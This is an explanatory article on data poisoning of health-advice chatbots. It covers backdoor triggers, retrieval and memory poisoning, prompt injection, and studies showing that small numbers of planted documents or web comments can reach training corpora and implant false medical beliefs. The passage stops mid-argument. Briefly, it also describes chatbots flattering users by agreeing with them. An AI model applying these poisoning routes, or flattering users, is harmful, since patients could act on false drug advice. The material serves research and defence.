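# Data poisoning of AI systems that give health and mental-health advice

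## What poisoning means for a chatbot that gives health advice

A health chatbot is any conversational AI system that people use for medical or mental-health advice, whether or not its maker built it for that. Examples include ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, and an app that a clinic sets up to answer its patients' questions. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data that such a system learns from or consults, so that its answers change in the way the attacker wants. The attack is older than today's chatbots. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace it in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images, which caused an image classifier to misread signs with those stickers.

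A large share of the public now asks chatbots about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer is least likely to be corrected when someone is making that decision. Mental-health use is less common. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had asked an AI tool for mental-health information or advice in the past year.

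### One question and the data behind its answer

Suppose a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and asks a health chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a good answer is to hold off and ask a pharmacist or doctor, who may suggest a different painkiller. Whether she gets that answer depends on data that enter the system at several points.

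The software first splits her question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name such as "warfarin" may become two or three tokens. The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. To the extent that the model has learned that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, many weights together make a warning likely after a question like hers, so nobody can look up a single entry and correct it.

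Those weights form mostly during pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge, mostly web-based corpus. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a loss, −log p(next token | preceding text). The more probability the model gave that token, the smaller the loss. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so pages that call the combination harmless make reassurance more probable, just as pages that warn of bleeding make a warning more probable.

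Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples that teaches the model a task, a manner or a specialty. A developer might collect several thousand patients' questions with pharmacists' answers, and the model would pick up the pharmacists' habit of asking about doses and other drugs. Many developers also train on human preferences. Raters compare two answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their marks. The training program then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The data here are the raters' judgements, which affect whether the woman gets a flat "no", a page of caveats or advice to ring her pharmacist.

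The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 practising physicians from 60 countries assessed over 600,000 outputs in two years for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's separate interface for medical questions. Their feedback influenced how the system words its recommendations and when it tells people to see a professional. According to the same article, OpenAI does not train its base models on conversations in that interface, which removes one way a stranger could add text to the training data.

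Other data reach the model only when the woman asks a question. In retrieval, the system turns her question into a search, collects passages from the results and adds them to the model's input. The model's weights stay the same, but the probabilities change because the model now predicts what follows her question and the passages together. ChatGPT does this for health questions, running a web search to keep its answers current, according to remarks by OpenAI's Adam Fry in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

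Some assistants also have a memory, meaning they keep notes about a user between conversations. If an earlier chat left a note that the woman takes warfarin, she can ask about ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin and still get the warning, but she may not get it if the note is wrong or missing. Medical records can provide similar information, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invites US users to connect theirs.

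The chatbot draws its answer from the distribution p(answer | θ, s, m, r, u). Here θ is the weights, s is the system prompt (standing instructions that the company running the chatbot puts ahead of every conversation), m is memory, r is the retrieved passages and u is the user's message. Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data affect the answer through θ, and their effect continues long after training. Retrieved pages and stored notes affect it through r and m, and only while they are present.

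### An exact definition

Let D be the data that the system would have had anyway, and D* a small set that an attacker adds. Write f(q; D) for the answer to a question q from a system built on D. The attacker picks a set of questions Q* and a set of welcome answers A*, and chooses D* to meet two conditions:

- f(q; D + D*) falls in A* whenever q is in Q*;
- f(q; D + D*) is about the same as f(q; D) for every other q.

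In the woman's case, Q* might contain every way of asking about warfarin and ibuprofen, and A* every answer that calls the combination safe. The other condition helps conceal the attack. A chatbot that got all drug questions wrong would soon be withdrawn, but one that was wrong about a single pair of drugs could still do well on a general medical test. Fendley and colleagues use the term "clean performance" for how closely the compromised model matches the original on inputs that the attacker left alone.

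The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted. If testers phrase the question in 100 ways and the poisoned chatbot calls the combination safe in 80 of them, the rate is 80%. If a clean chatbot makes the same mistake in 5 of the 100, the poison accounts for only 75 percentage points. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data, which researchers count in different units. Ten poisoned documents in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.1% by documents, but if each of the ten is ten times the usual length, they make up about 1% of the tokens.

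Fendley and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks on training and fine-tuning. That is too narrow for a health chatbot, since a planted page can change a user's answer through retrieval without altering the model's weights, and the user would have no way of noticing. The definition therefore has to include any data the system consults. Retrieval poisoning means planting documents so that a system retrieves them and repeats their content. Memory poisoning means planting an instruction or claim in the notes that an assistant keeps about a user.

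The formula is too narrow in one respect, because it covers only attacks that add data. Someone who removed the pages that warn of bleeding would also be altering data deliberately, and would leave no false sentence for anyone to find. Fendley and colleagues observe that almost all published work studies attacks that insert or substitute text, and they call deletion understudied. They also treat model poisoning as a separate category, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

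The attacker's choice of Q* makes a large practical difference. In a backdoor, the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour learned from poisoned data. If T(q) is the question q with the trigger in it, the attacker wants a false answer to T(q) and an unchanged answer to q. The woman therefore gets a proper warning unless her message contains the trigger, in which case she gets false reassurance. Fendley and colleagues describe triggers that are based on a concept or the syntax of a sentence, and an ordinary user could presumably include one of those by accident.

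Untriggered poisoning changes what a model says on a subject in ordinary use. T leaves the question unchanged, T(q) = q, so Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger". An attacker who wants to mislead patients they will never meet has reason to prefer it, because they cannot get those patients to type a trigger. But it is also easier to notice than a backdoor, because anyone who asks about the affected pair of drugs can see the false answer, whereas testers could ask a backdoored model a thousand questions without the trigger and find nothing wrong.

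### Deliberate and careless corruption

Careless curation can also let false or unsuitable material into training or retrieval data without anyone intending to corrupt the system. The table sorts cases by intent and by the point at which the data enter.

| | Data the system trains on | Data the system consults when answering |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** (data poisoning) | Someone publishes false pages about the two drugs for a later corpus to take in, or slips altered examples or ratings into a smaller training set | Someone plants a page for the chatbot to retrieve, or a false note in its memory |
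| **Careless** (careless curation) | A developer trains on web pages or patient forums without checking the medicine in them | A search returns an outdated leaflet, an advertisement or a joke, and the chatbot repeats it |

The columns matter for repair because removing a bad page from the search results ends its influence through retrieval, but removing it from a training corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it. The rows matter after the repair because an attacker can write a new page to replace the one removed, a risk that doesn't arise with an outdated leaflet.

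Real cases will not always fit a single cell. The same page may reach a chatbot first as a search result and a year later as part of a pretraining corpus. Intent is even harder to classify, because it is not visible in the text. A supplement seller who exaggerates to human readers, with no thought of chatbots, is not poisoning data under this definition, but the same words would count if the seller wrote them for a chatbot to pick up. Invented material, such as the made-up disease bixonimania, can also mislead a chatbot even when there is no attacker.

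### Other causes of a bad answer

A model trained on good data can still get the woman's question wrong. It may make up a fluent statement, which is usually called hallucination. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an explainer for doctors in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, lists hallucination among the risks that can lead to clinical errors. A model that has seen little text about an uncommon pair of drugs still has to generate a next token, and a statement that the drugs don't interact reads as smoothly as a warning that they do.

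Sycophancy, or flattery of the user, has a different origin. If the woman writes that she is sure ibuprofen is fine, a chatbot may agree with her, perhaps because honest raters tended to prefer agreeable answers. The preference data are then flawed in a way, but nobody meant to corrupt them. It would be poisoning if a group of raters had scored reassuring answers higher in order to make the chatbot reassure people about this combination.

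Some attacks don't touch the training data and instead change another term of p(answer | θ, s, m, r, u). In a jailbreak, users word their own message u to get around the model's restrictions, and the next person who asks an ordinary question still gets the usual answer. In an attack through the system prompt s, whoever runs the app, or has broken into it, can instruct a sound model to recommend one brand of painkiller to everybody. Replacing the instruction fixes the problem because the model itself is unchanged. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between attacks at answering time, which manipulate specific inputs, and poisoned training data, which embed false associations in the model's parameters.

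Prompt injection can overlap with data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the operator. A planted page with false claims about ibuprofen works because the model treats it as evidence, while a planted page with a command to disregard other sources works because the model treats it as an instruction. Both pages are retrieval poisoning, because someone planted them for retrieval, but the one with the command is also prompt injection. A command that the user pastes into a message from somewhere else is only prompt injection, unless it gets the assistant to save a note, in which case it also poisons the assistant's memory.

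### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A hospital case shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from the outside. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had used sodium bromide bought online instead for three months. In hospital he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and his doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, compared with a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3. He recovered over three weeks.

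The blood chemistry makes the diagnosis of bromism, or bromide toxicity, about as secure as a diagnosis gets, but what ChatGPT told the patient is less certain. His doctors had no access to the conversation and inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. Their account of the answer relies on the patient, who had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", as the doctors put it. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it had no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This showed that such an answer was possible, but the doctors could not say whether the patient got a similar one, since replies vary and build on earlier messages. Al-Sibai, in *Man Follows ChatGPT’s Advice and Poisons Himself*, wrote for the news site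 Futurism that ChatGPT had suggested he make the swap, which the doctors could not establish.

Even if the log were found and contained exactly that suggestion, it would not show that anyone had poisoned the data. Under the definition, somebody must have altered material on purpose, and the answer must have been different as a result. There is no evidence of either in this case, and the suggestion is easy to explain without them. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a model trained on accurate documents might well name it when someone asks what replaces chloride. The man needed the chatbot to ask what he wanted the salt for. The case may not even belong in the careless row of the table, because there may have been no false or unsuitable document. Old medical texts are a conceivable source, since many over-the-counter remedies of the early 20th century contained bromide salts,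 but nothing in the case points to them.

A harmful answer is weak evidence of poisoning if clean systems often give the same answer. By Bayes' rule, after someone sees a harmful answer H, the odds that the system is poisoned equal the earlier odds multiplied by P(H | poisoned) / P(H | clean). If clean systems give H half the time, that ratio cannot exceed 2, so a one-in-a-thousand probability of poisoning rises to at most about two in a thousand. Asking again does not help much, because a clean model that tends to give H will repeat it as consistently as a poisoned one. An investigator needs evidence about the training data, such as the planted documents or a comparison model trained without them.

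### Who might do it, and why

Sellers have the most obvious motive. A company with a headache supplement gains if chatbots recommend it, and it can try to make them do so by publishing on the open web, which feeds both pretraining corpora and search results. Ideological campaigners, such as people who oppose vaccination or psychiatric drugs, can use the same route. Even if they sincerely believe what they publish, it counts as poisoning if they set out to change the chatbot's answers.

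Insiders can reach data the public cannot. Abtahi and colleagues treat them as the main threat to AI in health care, because technicians, records staff and research coordinators can alter data during their normal work without access to the model's code. In one scenario, an insider corrupts the human feedback used to train a clinical language model so that it gives biased advice on medicines. They estimate that this would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, since the bias would look like ordinary variation between clinicians. They consider several possible motives for such attacks, including financial gain, harm to particular groups of patients, and damage to a rival health system. They state that their scenarios are projections, and none describes a documented incident.

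Abtahi and colleagues name states, competitors and insiders at the vendor as possible attackers in their supply-chain scenario. Such an attacker would corrupt a medical model at the company that supplies it, which they estimate could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. They rate their confidence in this scenario as medium, which in their scheme means that the support comes from analogous studies in related fields. A state might also have a use for a backdoor that lies idle for years, whereas a supplement seller needs the chatbot to recommend the product now.

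## False medical claims learned during pretraining

In untriggered poisoning, the model has to learn the false claim as if it were ordinary medical knowledge. This can happen during pretraining because the loss does not depend on whether the text is true.

Take the woman on warfarin again. Suppose a corpus contains many passages about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the next word is "safe" in a share π of them and "dangerous" in the rest. If the model gives "safe" the probability p, its average loss at that word is

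−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = π. The model therefore does best by copying the proportions in the corpus. If "safe" comes next in a tenth of the passages, a model that has learned them perfectly will produce it about one time in ten. This is a simplification, since a real model also draws on related text, such as general warnings about painkillers and bleeding. But it shows that the false text competes mainly with other text on the same subject, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh the rest of the web.

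In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained copies of the open model OLMo, adding passages about invented people and places that the model could not have seen before. The log probability of the invented facts jumped after each exposure and fell again while the model trained on other text, but the gains accumulated over ten exposures. Exact copies produced larger jumps than reworded versions, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the run the two had about the same effect. When the wording varied, the model did almost as well on paraphrased test sentences as on sentences it had seen word for word. A claim that appears in many forms in the corpus can therefore influence the answer to a question worded in a new way.

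### Does true text have an advantage?

A model might learn the truth even when true and false versions of a claim are equally common, because true statements agree with one another and mistakes vary. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

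A model with 86 million parameters (weights) preferred the correct solution to one with random errors 59.0% of the time, while smaller models showed no preference. When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models preferred the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time, depending on their size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so the result amounts to no preference. Models did slightly prefer the correct solution over one false rule of a different design, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

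This is a single-author preprint about small models and mathematics, so it is weak evidence about medicine. Still, it suggests that training protects least against the consistent errors an attacker would produce. An attacker can put the same false claim about a drug interaction on every planted page, while people who misremember the interaction will get it wrong in different ways.

How plausible a claim sounds may matter too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models a series of obviously true or obviously false claims, then used surprising truths and common misconceptions to test whether the models followed what is true or what sounds true. Performance swung back and forth during pretraining instead of improving steadily. Many dangerous medical claims sound sensible, for instance that a painkiller sold without a prescription must be safe to take with other medicines.

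### The simulated attack on the Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) describes the best-known medical experiment. The researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the corrupted data were more likely to propagate medical errors, but they scored as well as models trained on the uncorrupted data when tested on the open-source benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical models. The researchers also propose catching such errors by checking answers against a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts.

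The clean models' error rate provides a baseline, so the extra errors can be attributed to the poisoning. Alber and colleagues also had clinicians judge how harmful the generated passages were without knowing which model had produced them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) singles out this blinded review as going beyond the usual check of whether a model gets one altered fact wrong.

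NYU Langone, the hospital where the project's senior researcher, Eric Oermann, is a neurosurgeon, adds that an AI system wrote the false material, including a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. But the hospital also says, incorrectly, that the researchers injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". According to the paper's abstract, the target was the Pile. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government's health-care quality agency, likewise describes false information implanted in a training dataset. The error matters because it implies that somebody corrupted a chatbot that millions of people were using. The experiment showed what happens to a model that trains on a corrupted dataset, and it gives no evidence that any commercial chatbot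 has done so.

One false token in 100,000 could matter because most of a general corpus has nothing to do with the subject under attack, so the false tokens can be a much larger share of the text on that subject. If a corpus has k false tokens and m true tokens on a subject, the false share is π = k/(k + m). In an imaginary corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the corpus also held 3 million true tokens about a particular pair of drugs, a million false tokens would make up a quarter of the text on that pair. If it held a billion true tokens on a subject, as it might for vaccination, the same number of false tokens would make up only about 0.1%.

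### Why 55% and 0.001% are not comparable

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) report a much larger percentage in *Layer of Truth*, a study of continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps training a finished model on new text to keep it up to date. They paired true statements with plausible false ones. In one medical item, the correct term for the inability to sleep was insomnia and the false term was narcolepsy. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic articles. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false.

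In their abstract, Churina and colleagues report that 50 to 100% poisoning flipped over 55% of responses from correct to false, but their detailed results show rates above 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. The rate peaked at about 64% in the largest model. With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. With an even mixture of true and false statements, they did so in 27 to 33% of cases, even though they had learned the truth beforehand. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from correct to false answers without a stage of visible doubt.

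These percentages can't be compared directly with Alber and colleagues' 0.001%. The training text in *Layer of Truth* consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, so its poisoning rate is close to π, the false share of the training text on a subject. It doesn't measure how much of a normal corpus an attacker would have to corrupt. Churina and colleagues wrote 147,884 statements and trained on a subset. Even in the full set, 0.001% would be one or two statements. They also counted flipped answers to fixed questions, whereas Alber and colleagues looked for harm in generated medical text. The two figures therefore don't show that medical knowledge is tens of thousands of times easier to corrupt than general knowledge.

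In *Layer of Truth*, concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialised ones stayed comparatively stable. The formula for π might suggest the opposite, that obscure facts are the easiest to overturn because there is little true text about them. The difference may be because the experiment gave every fact similar exposure during the extra training, which removes the advantage that a common fact would have in a real corpus. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that well-known medical facts are safe.

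After training on the falsehoods in English, the models also gave fewer correct answers to the same questions in Russian, but their answers shifted more towards unclear ones than towards the planted falsehoods.

### Whether later training removes the falsehood

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, which might remove what it learned from poisoned data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this on models poisoned during pretraining. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied two common kinds of fine-tuning, one on example answers and the other on human preferences between answers.

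Three of the four attacks the researchers tried left a measurable effect. Two were backdoors, one making the model produce gibberish and the other making it repeat its private instructions. The third, called belief manipulation, had no trigger and is the one relevant to health advice. The researchers chose 50 comparisons between products (one favoured Pfizer over Moderna) and 50 between facts, and wrote dialogues in which an assistant always preferred the chosen side. For the factual comparisons, the chosen side was always wrong. After the later training, the poisoned models consistently leaned towards the planted answers, even on questions left out of the poisoned data. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not measurably survive.

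The lower figure often quoted from this work, persistence at 0.001%, applies only to the gibberish backdoor. The later result from the AI company Anthropic, that 250 documents can be enough, also concerns a simple backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did not test false beliefs below 0.1%, but that 0.1% covered the whole attack. If it was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each received about 0.001% of the corpus, or roughly a million tokens. That would be the same share as in the attack on the Pile, though here for a single comparison.

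In the belief experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the planted answer was more likely than the only other prepared answer. A chatbot might still write a third answer, for example that both vaccines are suitable and a doctor can advise.

In one later series of experiments, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on untriggered falsehoods such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then on clean text that left out the affected countries. After 2,048 more updates (adjustments of the weights), the false capitals appeared in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Chang and colleagues observed forgetting instead, but they trained their models on each invented fact at most ten times. In Tian and Rizoiu's main experiments, false statements made up between a fifth and just over a third of the training tokens, a share no attacker could expect to reach on the open web. Training on the correct statements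 restored the right answers, but not always the decisions that depended on them.

Tian and Rizoiu's other case is closer to ordinary misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Afterward, 15 of its 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the 15 were answers to questions that didn't mention arson. Only 7 of them repeated the posts' figure of 183, and others gave 13 or 133. A model trained on a false medical claim might similarly omit an invented statistic but still repeat that a vaccine causes a disease.

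### Medical exams and the safety of a model

The finding that corrupted models matched clean ones on benchmarks undermines a common argument for trusting health chatbots. It runs roughly like this:

1. The model scores as well on medical exam questions as a competent doctor.
2. A model that scores this well will seldom give dangerous advice on questions outside the exam.
3. So patients can use it safely.

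A poisoned model can still pass a medical exam, but its score is weaker evidence that it knows what the exam didn't test. For a human doctor, passing is some evidence of wider knowledge, because the facts on the exam are connected to others. Someone who has learned enough pharmacology to pass has probably also learned that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination, even if no question covered them. Poisoning aimed at a single pair of drugs can make a model wrong about that pair while leaving the rest of its pharmacology intact.

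An exam score would barely reflect the poisoning. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, two of them about the poisoned pair of drugs. A model that gets both wrong loses 0.2 percentage points. But the score of a model that normally answers 90% correctly would vary by about 0.95 points (one standard error) between such exams because the questions differ. The loss is too small to distinguish from that variation, and if the exam has no questions about the pair, there is no loss.

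Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that poisoning aimed at specific facts altered those facts while preserving a model's overall usefulness. Tian and Rizoiu tested poisoned models on MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions that includes medical subjects. A model trained on falsehoods about the spleen scored 0.2 points below one trained on matching true statements. Both scored about 8 points below the original model. A developer would have noticed that drop, but training on the true statements caused nearly as large a drop.

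*Layer of Truth* is a partial exception. Churina and colleagues say in their abstract that overall performance did not degrade, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell sharply. They fell much further than after the same training without poison. Scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness stayed mostly stable. Heavy poisoning can therefore lower scores on a general test, though not necessarily on the test a safety team would check first.

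High benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safe, even if nobody has poisoned it. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared seven models on a task of judging clinical priority, and five of them each got 39 of 40 cases right. When the same clinical content included the emotional language, contradictions and muddled timing of a real consultation, the models' performance diverged sharply. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions and found that accuracy and safety sometimes improve together. Giving the models evidence written by clinicians raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Other ways of improving the models raised some scores without making them safer to the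 same degree.

Alber and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against the premise than any of these, because it comes from comparing models trained on corrupted data with models trained on uncorrupted data. If two models have the same score but one produces more harmful text, the score can't show that a model is safe.

Better exams can come much closer to measuring what patients need. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them, for which 29 physicians judged whether each possible action would help or harm the patient. It also counts the harm of doing nothing, which a test of factual recall would miss. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to rate a single model's answers, and the panel flagged 13.4% of the answers to one set of exam-style clinical cases as critical. Such tests would still miss a poisoned fact that their questions didn't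 cover, and covering every drug interaction would be difficult because 1,000 drugs form 499,500 possible pairs.

### From research models to patients

All of this evidence concerns generated text. NYU Langone writes of "a significantly greater risk of medical harm", but the clinicians judged only passages that the models had produced. The woman on warfarin would come to harm only if she asked about the poisoned drug pair, received the false answer, trusted it over the leaflet in the box, took the ibuprofen and then bled. None of the experiments measured how often people would get from one of these steps to the next. A clinician may also recognise as dangerous an answer that a patient would find too strange to follow, such as advice to have brain surgery without anaesthesia. False reassurance about a common painkiller would probably do more damage, because people would believe it.

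The effect on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a new fact had more effect on a model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 1 billion, which suggests that larger models might learn falsehoods more readily. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size for planted beliefs, but they trained their models for only about 5% of a full run. A full run would include more true text on most subjects but could also include more false text, so it could make planted beliefs either weaker or stronger.

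The most serious limitation of these experiments is that the researchers put false text straight into the training data. An outsider's page has to be found by a web crawler and then get past the developer's filters and deduplication. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work for ignoring these steps. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that false beliefs written in ordinary English would pass most filters, which look for toxic or malformed text.

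## How many false documents it takes, and whether they reach the training data

An attacker has to get false text past a crawler and a developer's filters, and how hard that is depends first on how much text the attack needs. Researchers measure the amount either as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents, and for large models the two measures lead to very different conclusions about how hard the attack is.

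### A share of the corpus or a number of documents

If an attack needs a share r of the training tokens, the corpus has N tokens and each poisoned document has L tokens, the attacker needs

n = rN / L

documents. Take L = 1,680, the average in the experiment behind the well-known figure of 250 documents, and r = 0.001%, the share that Alber and colleagues replaced in the Pile. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is closer to what developers now use for large models, it is 150 million tokens, or about 89,000 documents.

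Models become harder to poison as their training data grow if success depends on the false documents' share of the data, but not if it depends on their number. If the number is what matters, the same 250 documents would work equally well in both corpora, even though they would make up 0.00016% of the smaller one and about 0.000003% of the larger. Growth might even help the attacker, since a larger crawl takes in more pages where strangers can leave text.

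### The experiment with 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out which measure predicts an attack's success. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The largest models were therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran every combination three times.

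The poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200.

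In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

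Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. Another possible reason is that a trigger can be a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the corpus. The true text m in the formula for the false share, π = k/(k + m), is then zero, so π = 1 however large the corpus is. Clean text then has no examples of the trigger followed by a different continuation, though it can still weaken the backdoor indirectly by shifting weights that the backdoor relies on.

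### From a web comment to a training corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had earlier examined whether an outsider could do the same, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some maintainers publish a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents later. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. They also examined datasets made from periodic copies of Wikipedia. A false edit that is live when the copy is made stays in the copy, even if volunteers undo it on the site minutes later.

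Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a digital fingerprint of the original. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They showed that an outsider can place chosen content in such a dataset, but did not measure what a language model would learn from that content.

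Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining corpus, so Graf and colleagues looked at ordinary web pages instead. They considered public comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own, and split the chance that a planted comment reaches a training corpus into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

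= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%,

where each probability after the first assumes that the comment got through the step before.

Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid interfering with real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text. They then ran software that turns web pages into plain text, and the planted text remained 71.9% of the time. Next, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rules on things such as length, repetition and blocked addresses, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three.

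The filters removed most pages but did little to distinguish planted comments from genuine ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters score a whole page, and a short comment changes that score very little. This may also explain why planted comments did not survive significantly more often after a language model revised them over several rounds with feedback from the filters.

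At a 0.13% chance of success per page, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting. But the 0.13% applies to a page picked at random, and most such pages have no comments. A comment already on a page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of entering the corpus, so an attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts.

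Other simplifications make the attack look easier than it is. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form open to people without an account. Spam filters and moderators would stop or delete some comments, and Graf and colleagues posted none on live sites. They sampled pages that a crawler had already visited, so the estimate assumes the crawler returns after the comment appears. They tested only one set of training-data filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes, but planted comments would reach that share only if someone tried to post on every page in the crawl.

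An attacker could also buy advertisements to put text on thousands of other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements when they examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents were not part of the page's text. A few slots did contain text, but it consisted of automatic topic links and stray code rather than anything advertisers had written.

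### Could 250 documents corrupt medical advice?

These findings are easy to combine into an alarming argument about health chatbots:

1. About 250 poisoned documents are enough for a model of any size.
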